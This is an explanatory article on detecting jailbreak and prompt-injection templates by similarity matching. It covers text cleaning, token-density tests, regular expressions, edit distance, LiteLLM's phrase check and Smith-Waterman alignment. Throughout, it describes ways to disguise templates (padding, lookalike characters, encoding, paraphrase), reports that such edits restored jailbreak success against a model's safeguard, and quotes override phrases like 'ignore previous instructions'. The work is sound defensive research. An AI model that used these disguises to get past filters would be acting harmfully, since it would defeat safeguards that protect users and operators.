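# Detecting disguised jailbreak prompts by their similarity to known templates

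## What is a jailbreak template, and how does a known one come back in disguise?

Large language models such as ChatGPT go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give answers that its safety training would refuse. Companies that run these models can screen incoming prompts with a detector, a separate program that decides whether to let each one through to the model. One way to build a detector is to collect known jailbreaks in a template library and measure how closely each new prompt resembles them. Attackers may add fifty words to an old jailbreak, swap its paragraphs or replace half its letters with lookalikes, and an exact search for the old text then finds nothing.

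### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the application operator's. The attacker may type it into the chat, or plant it in an email that the model will summarise or a document that the application will fetch. Security writers disagree about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", considers them different. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, so typing a jailbreak into a bare chatbot does not count. He defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters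 inside the model.

Sequence alignment, a technique from biology for matching two strings despite gaps and changes, has had little direct testing against attack prompts, and most of that testing concerns prompt injection, which Willison distinguishes from jailbreaking. It comes from *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher who tested the project's own detector. Most samples in its public test sets are shorter than a hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Jailbreaks are much longer, and *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 555 tokens in a collection of 1,405. Applying results from the short texts to jailbreaks therefore requires inference.

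### Template and payload

Most of those 555 tokens have nothing to do with any particular harmful request. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well detectors keep working as jailbreaks change, represents a malicious prompt as *e* ∥ *p*, where the exploit *e* is the wording that gets round the safety training and the payload *p* is the harmful request joined to it. The exploit is more commonly called a template, the reusable part of an attack prompt into which different requests fit. Templates often mark the place for the request. On JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them in 2023, templates had a bracketed placeholder that the user replaced with a request.

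A template that works with any payload is worth sharing, while the work of writing a prompt around one request serves only a single use. Piet and colleagues therefore expect reusable jailbreaks to be more common, and they believe most jailbreaks seen so far are reusable. Their sorting of the data gives this only weak support. From 2,674 supposed jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection, they removed 1,036 as single-purpose role-plays, mostly long stories meant to draw explicit content out of a model, and ended with about 900 reusable ones. These are counts of forum posts rather than attacks on a service, and one popular template may account for more attempts than a thousand one-off stories. Piet and colleagues had no provider's logs to show how often each kind was used.

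When attackers reuse templates, a defender can store far fewer entries by keeping the templates instead of complete prompts. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat and simulated ten months of use, drawing ten prompts a day. Half the draws favoured templates with the most net votes, and the other half favoured those whose votes were rising fastest. They then gave each of the 3,000 resulting prompts its own harmful payload, which made about forty different prompts per template. A library of the 76 templates has an entry to match against every one of these prompts, whereas a list of complete prompts needs 3,000 entries and has no exact match for the next payload. Because the simulation used votes as a stand-in for use, it doesn't measure how often people actually sent these prompts.

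Shorter phrases recur too. Piet and colleagues searched the forum collection for a few stock phrases they had noticed in popular templates and found 318 candidates, 223 of which were confirmed as reusable jailbreaks when checked by hand. A library can therefore include short attack phrases as well as whole templates, though some matches will be false.

### How templates spread and changed in 2023

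Shen and colleagues gathered their 1,405 jailbreaks from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Amateurs did most of the posting, and 632 of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest of them posted 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days.

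New templates usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. The first prompt of the oldest large family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants (edited copies of a known template) began to appear elsewhere a month later. From September, the websites became the main place for sharing. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a defender who collected prompts only from open sites would have found it about three and a half months late.

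Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by Levenshtein similarity to find which belonged together. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, and the similarity score rescales it so that identical texts score 1. The researchers linked two prompts when their similarity exceeded 0.5, a cut-off they chose after inspecting the distribution of scores. Only about 4,500 of some 986,000 possible pairs (0.457%) passed. The Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many more internal links than chance would produce, then sorted the prompts into 131 communities. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, so the number depends little on the choice of algorithm.

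About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger communities spread over seven sources and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest the difference arises because people copy and adapt templates that work and drop the rest.

This is encouraging for defenders, but a character-by-character comparison can only group copies that still share much of their text. It would have placed a thorough rewrite of a famous template in another community, or in none. The study therefore shows that many variants in 2023 stayed close to the wording of related prompts, but not how many others had changed too much for the comparison to match them.

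### Eight ways to edit a template

The table shows eight kinds of edit, using the harmless sentence "Water the green plants before you lock the door" in place of a jailbreak template.

| Edit | The sentence afterwards | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Sprinkle the leafy shrubs before you bolt the gate. | The order, slot by slot; few of the main words |
| Insertion (padding) | Water the green plants, as we said on Monday, before you finally lock the door. | Every word, in order, with gaps |
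| Deletion | Water plants before you lock door. | The remaining words, in order |
| Splicing | Water the green plants and leave the key on the shelf. | An unbroken piece of the original, joined to a piece of something else |
| Reordering | Before you lock the door, water the green plants. | Every word; order only within each part |
| Character disguise | W4ter the gr3en pl4nts bef0re you l0ck the d00r. | Everything for a human reader; few exact words for a program |
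| Encoding (each letter moved one place) | Xbufs uif hsffo qmbout cfgpsf zpv mpdl uif epps. | No readable words until someone decodes it, then all of them |
| Full paraphrase | Nobody goes home until every pot on the sill has had a drink. | Roughly the meaning |

Padding and deletion are the mildest disguises. They leave the remaining original wording in order, so a comparison that tolerates gaps can find it. Splicing and reordering keep blocks of the original wording, but a method that requires one continuous match from start to finish may match only part of it. Character disguise and encoding hide the wording without destroying it. If text cleaning can reverse them, it recovers the full original text.

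Substituting one word in twenty leaves most of the wording intact, while substituting nearly every word, as in the table, leaves only the order: an action, a thing acted on, a deadline, another action. A program can still recognise that pattern if it has some way to treat "sprinkle" as a possible substitute for "water". Full paraphrase removes the order too, so only the meaning can be compared. Attackers also combine edits, so a real variant may need cleaning before it can be compared, and may then still contain both padding and new words.

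### What an edited copy has to keep

Comparing a prompt with a library of known templates is useful only if a variant must keep something of the original to work. If an attacker could change everything about a template and still get past the safety training, knowing the original would not help detect the variant.

Munirathinam argues for a version of this by analogy with biology. A replaced word resembles a mutation, a filler word an insertion, and a missing word a deletion, and related attacks share a structure, as related proteins do. The analogy is imperfect because proteins change in small steps, while an attacker can rewrite the whole text at once. Each step must leave a working protein, which is why distant relatives still look alike. Attackers can also have a language model do the rewriting. When Shen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rephrase jailbreaks for an experiment, it declined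 less than 1% of the time.

In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. With that version, the success rate of the best template in Shen and colleagues' main test fell from 0.998 to 0.477, where 1 would mean that the model answered every forbidden question. The average over all the templates fell from 0.685 to 0.103. The new version refused even to add one and one when the sum was inside a template that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Since the sum is harmless, the refusal suggests that the safeguard reacted to the templates themselves.

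They then edited the templates and tried again. Random typing errors in 10% of the words brought the best result back up to 0.857. Translating the templates into Chinese and back gave 0.600, and having a language model rephrase them in two styles gave 0.687 and 0.714. The averages were less regular, at 0.388 with errors in 5% of the words but 0.279 with errors in 10%. Perhaps the extra errors made some templates harder to detect but also less effective, as the assumption would predict, though the experiment did not test this.

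At the least, many edited copies kept enough of the original for the model to follow but too little for the safeguard to recognise. The assumption can therefore be true and still not help a particular detector, if the edits preserve only the meaning and the detector compares letters.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector of this kind scores each prompt by how closely it matches a known template, and flags the prompt when this similarity score exceeds a threshold. Four counts describe the results of any test. The counts below come from Munirathinam's trial of 26 older detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against assistants that use software tools. Those detectors were built on fixed text patterns and did not use alignment.

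| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Harmless | 11 | 86 | 97 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 17 of 35, or 0.486. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, 11 of 97, or 0.113. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, 17 of 28, or 0.607. F1 combines precision and recall into one number by dividing twice their product by their sum, which gives 0.540. Raising the threshold normally lowers both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

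Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 900 attacks but also stops 9,990 harmless prompts, so its precision is about 8%. On a test set made up half of attacks, its precision would be 99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision on the live service to only about 47%. For this reason, Piet and colleagues fix the false positive rate first, at levels as low as 0.1%, and then measure how many attacks the detector still finds.

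## How far do text cleaning and plain string comparison go?

When an attacker has disguised or encoded a template's characters, a detector can try to restore ordinary text before comparing it with the library of known templates. The simplest methods compare only characters, using an exact search, a hand-written pattern, or a count of the edits that separate two strings.

### Cleaning the text

*prompt-shield*, the open-source detector that Munirathinam tested, cleans each prompt before running its checks. It starts with Unicode normalisation. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes several forms of many letters, such as the full-width letters used in Japanese typesetting and the bold letters used in mathematics. A rule called NFKC replaces these forms with the ordinary letter.

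The program then deletes zero-width characters, which are invisible on a screen but cause software to treat one word as two. Next it replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble. NFKC doesn't change these letters because they belong to a different alphabet. The last cleaning step reduces each run of spaces to one. Another component looks for encoded text and decodes it.

| Step | Before | After |
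|---|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation | ｐｌａｎｔｓ (full-width letters) | plants |
| Removal of invisible characters | pla·nts (the dot stands for a zero-width space) | plants |
| Mapping of look-alikes | plаnts (with a Cyrillic а) | plants |
| Decoding of Base64, which writes data in 64 plain characters | cGxhbnRz | plants |
| Decoding of ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places | cynagf | plants |

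Invisible characters have to be removed before decoding, because a zero-width character inside a Base64 string can stop the decoder. The decoded text may also be disguised, in which case it needs a second round of cleaning. The detector can use the cleaned copy only for detection and pass the original to the model, so the model still receives a genuine Russian sentence intact even if the look-alike step garbles the copy.

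Nothing marks a stretch of text as Base64, so a program has to guess which parts of a prompt are encoded, decode them and check whether the result is readable. prompt-shield does this for Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and the codes used in web addresses and web pages. This method doesn't work on a newly invented cipher, because the program has no decoder for it.

Digits that replace letters are hard to convert back because one digit can stand for more than one letter. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) used a substitution table in which both "i" and "l" become "1", so "will" becomes "w111", which has eight possible readings. Choosing the right one takes a dictionary or a statistical model, such as the hidden Markov models that spam researchers have used. Changing every 4 into an "a" would also spoil "4 pm", so a detector should compare both the original and the restored version with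 its library.

Text cleaning cannot undo edits made in ordinary characters. It leaves synonyms, padding, reordering and translation unchanged, along with most misspellings, such as the typing errors that helped old templates work again in Shen and colleagues' experiment.

There is little evidence on how much cleaning adds to detection. prompt-shield's headline figure is 92.3% of attacks caught in a small mixed test that includes encoded ones, which is consistent with 36 of 39. That figure covers the whole package, so the effect of cleaning can't be separated from that of the detectors.

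### Counting characters per token

A detector can also flag disguised text that it cannot decode. Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair of units during training, so common words end up as single tokens while rare strings stay in small pieces. Disguised text consists mostly of rare strings, so Zychlinski and Kainan of the software company JFrog flag a prompt if its average number of characters per token is too low.

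The tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits a 613-character passage from the "I have a dream" speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Moving each letter three places along the alphabet raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. With this tokeniser, the test flags text that averages fewer than 2.92 characters per token, so it flags only the shifted version.

The full trial used 19,816 English prompts from seven open datasets, each disguised in five ways: Base64, binary code, a three-place letter shift, digits in place of letters, and reversed text. Four tokenisers then processed the originals and the disguised versions, about 120,000 prompts in all.

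| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on reversed text | Accuracy on each of the other four disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Zychlinski and Kainan call this accuracy near-perfect, but it doesn't show the false positive rate. For each tokeniser, accuracy is the same on four very different disguises. The four comparisons share only the plain prompts, so the errors are probably plain prompts that the test wrongly flagged. Plain prompts make up half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would mean a false positive rate of about 0.8%. The same arithmetic gives about 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would therefore get between 4,000 and 12,000 false alarms a day,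 if its traffic resembles the test data. The rate may be higher on real traffic, since computer code, serial numbers and legitimate Base64 also tend to break into short tokens.

They chose each threshold based on its results on this dataset and reported accuracy on the same data, without mentioning a held-out set. A single threshold fitted to 120,000 prompts can hardly overfit much. It is less certain that other kinds of text would behave like these seven datasets.

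Chinese and Arabic cause a known failure. Both have few characters per token even when nobody has disguised anything, so the test confuses them with encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an old model trained mostly on English. It often needs several tokens for one Chinese character, and each of those tokens, decoded by itself, comes out as at least one meaningless character. They add up the lengths of the separately decoded tokens and divide by the length of the prompt:

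Σ length(decode(*t*)) / length(*p*)

Here *t* runs over the tokens of the prompt *p*. The result is 1 for text in Latin letters and digits, disguised or not, and greater than 1 for Chinese or Arabic. This stops the false alarms on those languages, but Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised Chinese or Arabic. Their five disguises also exclude look-alike letters and invisible characters.

Mixed prompts matter more for jailbreaks, because an attacker can leave most of a template in plain English and encode only the payload. The plain part then raises the average above the threshold. They therefore apply the test to a short window that moves along the prompt. They found that the test works on disguised texts of only about three tokens, and they show one mixed prompt in which a five-token window picks out the encoded part, but they give no error rate for mixed prompts. A jailbreak of 555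 tokens, the average in Shen and colleagues' collection, contains 551 five-token windows, and a single unusual name or number in any of them might set off a false alarm.

The test adds very little computation, since an application has to split the prompt into tokens anyway. Zychlinski and Kainan also compared it with perplexity, which requires running a language model to measure how improbable a text is. Counting characters per token clearly separated plain from disguised prompts, while perplexity alone, measured with three small models, did not. A flag from this test only means that the text is unusual. It can't identify a template or distinguish a disguised jailbreak from harmless text that has been disguised, so a detector with a template library still has to decode the text before comparing it.

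### Exact matching and regular expressions

The simplest way to compare cleaned text is an exact search. A program can compute a short fingerprint of every stored text and look up a new prompt's fingerprint in one step, however large the library, but this finds only verbatim copies of complete prompts. Because payloads change, the detector should instead search the prompt for the fixed stretches of each template, although a single changed letter in a stretch prevents it from matching.

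A regular expression is a pattern that allows some variation in the text it matches. It can list alternatives, mark words as optional and leave gaps of a set size. The pattern `water( \w+){0,3} plants` matches "water", then up to three words, then "plants", so it finds both "water the green plants" and "water plants". It misses versions with four words in the gap, and "sprinkle the leafy shrubs", because the pattern doesn't include those words. It also matches "water lilies and other plants", which is unrelated to the original instruction. Wider gaps and longer lists of alternatives catch more variants but also produce more false matches.

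prompt-shield, which relies heavily on such patterns, shows how much can depend on a few phrases. In one test its developer inserted five payloads into eight harmless prompts by five methods, making 200 prompt injections. Two of the methods include an open command to ignore the earlier instructions, and the detector flagged all 80 of those attacks. The other three leave the command out, and for each of them it flagged 16 of 40. Sixteen is what two payloads in eight prompts would give, so perhaps the detector recognised two of the payloads wherever they appeared and never responded to the method at all. Switching on the package's machine-learning classifier changed nothing.

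A larger test with InjecAgent, a public collection of malicious tool outputs, gave similar results. The detector flagged 198 of 510 instructions to do direct harm, and all 510 once they included an override command. On a set of 116 mostly subtle prompts from the company deepset, the pattern detectors alone had an F1 of 0.033, which is consistent with finding one attack out of 60. All these results come from the developer and concern prompt injection, not jailbreaks. They are believable because they reflect poorly on the developer's own detector. The finding that a regular expression recognises the wordings its writer anticipated should also apply to jailbreaks.

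### Edit distance

Edit distance needs no list of anticipated variants. Shen and colleagues used the Levenshtein version to group jailbreaks. A small grid shows how a program computes it for "lock" and "l0cks", which replaces the "o" with a zero and adds an "s".

| | – | l | 0 | c | k | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **l** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
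| **c** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **k** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each cell holds the smallest number of edits that turn the beginning of "lock", down to that row, into the beginning of "l0cks", up to that column. To fill a cell, the program takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally above to the left plus 1 if the two letters differ or plus 0 if they agree. In symbols:

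*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *D*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* }

where *c* is 0 for equal letters and 1 for different ones. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 2: one substitution and one insertion.

The padded sentence from the table of edits, "Water the green plants, as we said on Monday, before you finally lock the door", contains all 48 characters of the original, including the full stop, plus 31 new ones, so its distance from the original is 31. Dividing that distance by the length of the longer text, 79, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.61, which is above the cut-off of 0.5 that Shen and colleagues used.

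More padding would lower the similarity score. If a template has *n* characters and the prompt has a larger number, *L*, the edit distance is at least *L* − *n*, so the similarity can be no higher than *n*/*L*. Once payload and filler make the prompt more than twice as long as the template, the score is below 0.5 even if every character of the template remains. Whole-text edit distance works for grouping prompts of similar length, but to find a template inside a longer prompt, the detector has to compare the template with parts of the prompt.

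It is also slow. Comparing two texts of about 2,600 characters, roughly the length of an average jailbreak, requires a grid of nearly 7 million cells. Comparing one prompt with 76 templates of that length would take about half a billion cells, unless the program uses a faster variant or first rules out most templates, for example by counting the short word sequences they share with the prompt.

### A window of the phrase's length

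LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, passes requests from applications to models from many providers. A built-in check compares parts of the prompt with short attack phrases. The current documentation, *In-memory Prompt Injection Detection*, describes it as a similarity check against a pre-generated list of attacks. The check covers the request text, tool outputs and attached text files. The gateway can't scan audio, video or PDF attachments, so it rejects requests that contain them unless the operator allows them.

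The code in LiteLLM's *Prompt Injection Detection* (2025) builds the phrases from three lists: eleven verbs or verb phrases that mean "ignore", eight words such as "previous" (one of them blank), and five endings such as "and start over" (one of them also blank). Of the 440 possible combinations, the program keeps the 376 that have at least three words. LiteLLM (2024) added this minimum length in March of that year to reduce false alarms.

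For each phrase, the program slides a window of the same length along the lower-case prompt, one character at a time. It compares each window with the phrase using SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool. SequenceMatcher finds the longest run of characters that two strings share, then repeats the search on either side of that run until nothing matches. Its ratio is twice the number of matched characters divided by the total length of both strings. Because the window and phrase are equally long, this is the share of the phrase that matched. The program rejects the prompt as soon as one window's ratio exceeds the threshold. An earlier version of the file, *prompt injection detection*, sets the threshold at 0.7, and the 2025 version reads it from a constant stored elsewhere.

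The 28-character phrase "ignore previous instructions" is a clear example, although none of LiteLLM's own phrases contains the word "instructions". If the prompt is "ignore all of the previous instructions", the best window is its last 28 characters, "of the previous instructions". SequenceMatcher matches the 23-character run "e previous instructions" and a separate "o". That makes 24 of 28 characters, a ratio of 0.857, so the program would reject the prompt.

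The harmless "follow the previous instructions" also scores 0.857. Its best window is "ow the previous instructions", and the same 24 characters match. In both cases the window cuts off the verb, and the only letters of "ignore" that still match are "o" and "e". The words "previous instructions" and the space before them account for 22 matching characters, which alone would score 0.786. The check withstands this padding only because it would reject almost any mention of previous instructions.

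LiteLLM's real phrases have the same problem. One of them, "do not follow previous", has 22 characters. A prompt that begins "please follow the previous" matches 16 of them, for a ratio of 0.727, and the program rejects it. The documentation's example of an attack is "Ignore previous instructions" followed by a question about the weather. It matches 22 of the 30 characters in the stored phrase "ignore previous and start over", for a ratio of 0.733. Sixteen of those matches come from "ignore previous" and the space after it. The other six are letters in "instructions" that happen to occur in the same order in "and start over", and without them the ratio would be 0.533. Adjusting the threshold offers little help because the first prompt's ratio of 0.727 is so close to the attack's 0.733.

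SequenceMatcher's underlying fault is that it counts every character equally, so replacing "ignore" with "follow" reverses the command but changes only a few letters. Equal counting also lets it tolerate some disguise. In the illustration, up to eight of the 28 characters can be wrong before the ratio falls below the threshold. The window's fixed length is a second fault, because each character of padding inside a phrase pushes one character of the phrase out of the window. If long padding splits the phrase near its middle, no window can hold both halves, and the match falls to about half the phrase plus a few letters that match by chance.

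### The cost of trying every window

To find a phrase of *m* characters in a prompt of *L* characters, the program may have to compare the phrase with all *L* − *m* + 1 windows of that length. Checking a jailbreak of 2,600 characters against 376 phrases takes nearly a million comparisons, and checking a document of 100,000 characters takes more than 37 million. The search can stop early if an attack matches a phrase, but a harmless prompt always requires every comparison.

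In March 2026, the contributor xr843 (2026) proposed a repair, *fix(security): fix prompt injection detection*, and reported that the nested loops block the server for 60 to 90 seconds on large inputs. During that time, the server can't answer automatic health checks from Kubernetes, the software that manages many such servers, so Kubernetes restarts it. The default settings make the stall worse. LiteLLM normally runs a single worker process, according to documentation from the network company WiLine, so one slow check holds up every other request. Anybody could accidentally cause this by submitting a long, harmless document.

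The proposed change moves the comparison to a separate thread, which lets the server respond to other requests but does not change the number of comparisons. Python's SequenceMatcher has a faster function that gives an upper limit on the ratio, which a program could use to skip windows that cannot pass. The 2025 code computes the full ratio every time.

xr843 found another fault in the same file. LiteLLM lets operators add a second check, in which a language model judges the prompt, but an error in the way the gateway called the code meant that this check never ran. Operators who had switched on both were relying on the string comparison alone.

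## How does sequence alignment recognise a padded or reworded template?

LiteLLM's check misses padded phrases because its window has a fixed length, and it confuses "follow" with "ignore" because it counts letters. Sequence alignment, which biologists use to find related genes and proteins, can compare whole words, leave gaps where an attacker has inserted filler, and give partial credit when one word replaces another.

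An alignment places two sequences side by side, with a dash wherever one of them has no counterpart for an item in the other. In this example the prompt contains two synonyms and one extra word:

| Template | water | the | – | green | plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | sprinkle | the | small | green | shrubs |
| Score | +2 | +3 | −1 | +3 | +2 |

The column scores add up to 9. They follow the rules of d028, the alignment detector in prompt-shield, which gives +3 for identical words, +2 for synonyms, and −1 for a mismatch or a gap.

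### Global and local alignment

Even short texts have many possible alignments. A four-word phrase and a seven-word prompt have 2,241, if different orders of gaps count separately. In 1970, Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published a way to find the best one without trying them all. Their algorithm fills in a grid like the one for edit distance, but each cell holds the highest score so far instead of the smallest number of edits:

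*F*(*i*, *j*) = max{ *F*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ), *F*(*i*−1, *j*) − *g*, *F*(*i*, *j*−1) − *g* }

Here *s*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ) is the score for pairing word *i* of the template with word *j* of the prompt, and *g* is the gap penalty, the score lost for each unpaired word. The bottom right cell holds the final score. This is global alignment, because it accounts for every word of both texts.

Global alignment scores the whole of both texts, so it is unsuitable for finding a phrase inside a long prompt. Suppose a 500-word prompt contains a four-word template phrase word for word. The four matches earn 12 points, but each of the other 496 words lowers the score by a point, so the total is −484. Harmless prompts that share no words with the template score −500 if they are 500 words long and −100 if they are 100 words long. Any threshold low enough to flag the attack would therefore also flag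 the short harmless prompt.

Temple Smith and Michael Waterman solved this problem in 1981 with local alignment, which finds the best-scoring match between a stretch of one sequence and a stretch of the other. Their formula adds a zero to the choices:

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{ 0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ), *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − *g*, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − *g* }

Whenever the running total would become negative, the zero discards everything before that point and lets a new match begin. The result is the highest value in the grid, so a match can also end anywhere. This works only if aligning unrelated words lowers the score on average. If it raised the score, the best match would grow to cover both texts, as in global alignment.

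### Filling in the grid

The grid below uses d028's scores to compare the phrase "water the green plants" with the prompt "please sprinkle the small green shrubs today". "Water" and "sprinkle" count as synonyms, as do "plants" and "shrubs". Bold type marks the best match.

| | – | please | sprinkle | the | small | green | shrubs | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
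| water | 0 | 0 | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | **5** | **4** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| green | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | **9** | 8 |

"Please" matches nothing in the phrase, so its column contains only zeros. In the cell for "water" and "sprinkle", the program adds 2 to the zero diagonally up and to the left. "The" is an exact match and raises the total to 5.

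"Small" has no counterpart in the phrase. In the column for "small", the cell in the row for "the" can take 5 − 1 = 4 from the left, 1 − 1 = 0 from the diagonal, or 0 − 1 = −1 from above. The program keeps the highest, 4, which means skipping "small" and subtracting one point. "Green" then adds 3 and "shrubs" adds 2, for a total of 9. Including "today" would reduce the total to 8, so the match ends before it.

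The program recovers the alignment by starting at the 9 and following the choices back until it reaches a zero. This also shows where in the prompt the match lies, which helps anyone reviewing the flag. Adding filler before "please" or after "today" would not lower the score of 9, however long the filler was.

### Substitution matrices

Smith and Waterman's algorithm finds the highest-scoring alignment, so its results depend heavily on the substitution matrix, the table of scores for matching one word with another. A matrix that gives every pair of different words the same score would rate "sprinkle" no higher than "piano" as a replacement for "water".

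Biologists derive such tables from data. The best-known family is BLOSUM, which Steven and Jorja Henikoff published in 1992 for the twenty amino acids that make up proteins. They collected stretches of related proteins that line up without gaps and counted how often each pair of amino acids shared a column. They compared that count with the number that chance would produce, given how common each amino acid is:

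*s*(*a*, *b*) = 2 log₂( observed frequency of the pair / frequency expected by chance )

They rounded the result to a whole number. A score of +2 means the pair turns up about twice as often as expected by chance, and −2 means about half as often. In BLOSUM62, the most widely used version, isoleucine paired with valine, a chemically similar amino acid, scores +3, while tryptophan paired with aspartate scores −4.

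Identical pairs also score differently. Two alanines score 4, while two tryptophans score 11, because tryptophan is rare and so unlikely to match by chance. A comparison of prompts could likewise give a match on "instructions" more weight than a match on "the".

The 62 in BLOSUM62 comes from a correction for near-duplicates. The Henikoffs grouped sequences that were at least 62% identical and counted each group as one, so that many copies of the same protein could not dominate the counts. A table built from jailbreak variants would need a similar correction, since users copy some templates far more than others.

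Such a table would also need far more data than one for amino acids. Twenty amino acids form 210 pairs, counting each amino acid with itself, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words forms about 50 million. Most of those pairs would never occur in any collection of jailbreaks. Grouping synonyms by hand avoids this problem, but the scores then reflect someone's judgement of which words attackers swap, rather than counts of actual swaps.

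### The d028 detector

Local alignment had uses outside biology long before anyone tried it on attack prompts. Scholars have used it to find passages that one text reuses from another. In *Intrusion Detection: A Bioinformatics Approach* (2003), Scott Coull and colleagues aligned the commands typed in a session with the account owner's earlier commands to find intruders. They flagged low scores, which suggested that somebody else was typing, whereas a template detector flags high ones.

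Munirathinam knows of no earlier work that applied local alignment with a synonym table to prompt injection. The preprint, first posted in April 2026 and revised in July, describes d028 as one of seven techniques borrowed from other fields.

d028 splits a prompt into lower-case words and aligns them with each phrase in its library. Its substitution matrix has 15 groups of synonyms, such as words for ignoring, for instructions and for revealing. Any two different words from one group score +2. The program converts each phrase's best score to a common scale and flags the prompt if the result is greater than 0.6. The detector caught more reworded injections than the older patterns did in Munirathinam's tests, at the cost of more false alarms on one set of harmless prompts.

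The preprint gives two different counts of the detector's phrases. Its main description gives 187 attack sequences in 20 categories, but a later passage describes a matrix made by hand for about 80 templates, mostly commands to override earlier instructions. Perhaps Munirathinam wrote the matrix with those 80 in mind, and the library also holds others. The *prompt-shield* documentation supports the larger count, with about 180 sequences in 13 categories.

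Munirathinam took the 187 sequences from the regular expressions of the package's first twenty detectors. Alignment therefore helps the package catch variants of attack phrases it already contained, but doesn't add new kinds of attack. The sequences are short phrases rather than whole jailbreak templates, so d028 can recognise a jailbreak only if the prompt contains wording close to one of them.

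The preprint gives no formula for converting the scores, although the conversion strongly affects which prompts are flagged. The documentation describes the step as dividing by the length of the sequence. If length meant the number of words, a prompt that shared one word with a four-word phrase would be flagged, because its score of 3/4 is above the 0.6 threshold. Dividing by the phrase's score against itself, which is 3 points per word, makes more sense.

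According to the preprint, the score must be strictly greater than 0.6 because ordinary openings such as "show me the" can match the beginning of an attack phrase. This supports the reading above, since those three words would score 9 out of 15, or exactly 0.6, against a five-word phrase.

A blog post by Munirathinam (2026), *How Smith-Waterman (from bioinformatics) catches prompt injections that regex misses*, also supports this with the program's output for one reworded attack. The prompt contains "disregard your prior directives", which the program matches to the phrase "disregard prior rules" with a score of 0.78. The two exact matches earn 3 points each, the synonym earns 2 and the inserted word loses 1, for a total of 7. The phrase scores 9 against itself, and 7/9 is 0.78.

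The text of the same post is inconsistent with that output in several places. It says the prompt matched "ignore all previous instructions", but the prompt would score only 5 out of 12, or 0.42, against that template. It also shows a different matrix, with graded scores of up to +4 for synonyms, and says that the program removes common words before aligning. Removing "your" under the preprint's scores would give 8 out of 9, or 0.89. The printed 0.78 therefore fits the preprint's description better than the post's. These are inferences from published numbers, and the tolerance calculated below depends on them.

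### How much editing d028 tolerates

A phrase of *m* words scores 3*m* against itself. Replacing a word with a synonym or inserting a word lowers the score by one point. Replacing an inner word with one that the matrix doesn't list as a synonym lowers it by four, because the phrase loses the three points for the match and another for the mismatch. Deleting an inner word also lowers it by four. Replacing or deleting the first or last word lowers the score by only three, because a local alignment can leave that word out.

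The program flags the prompt only if the total loss is less than 40% of 3*m*, or 1.2 points per word of the phrase. A four-word phrase can therefore lose four points but not five.

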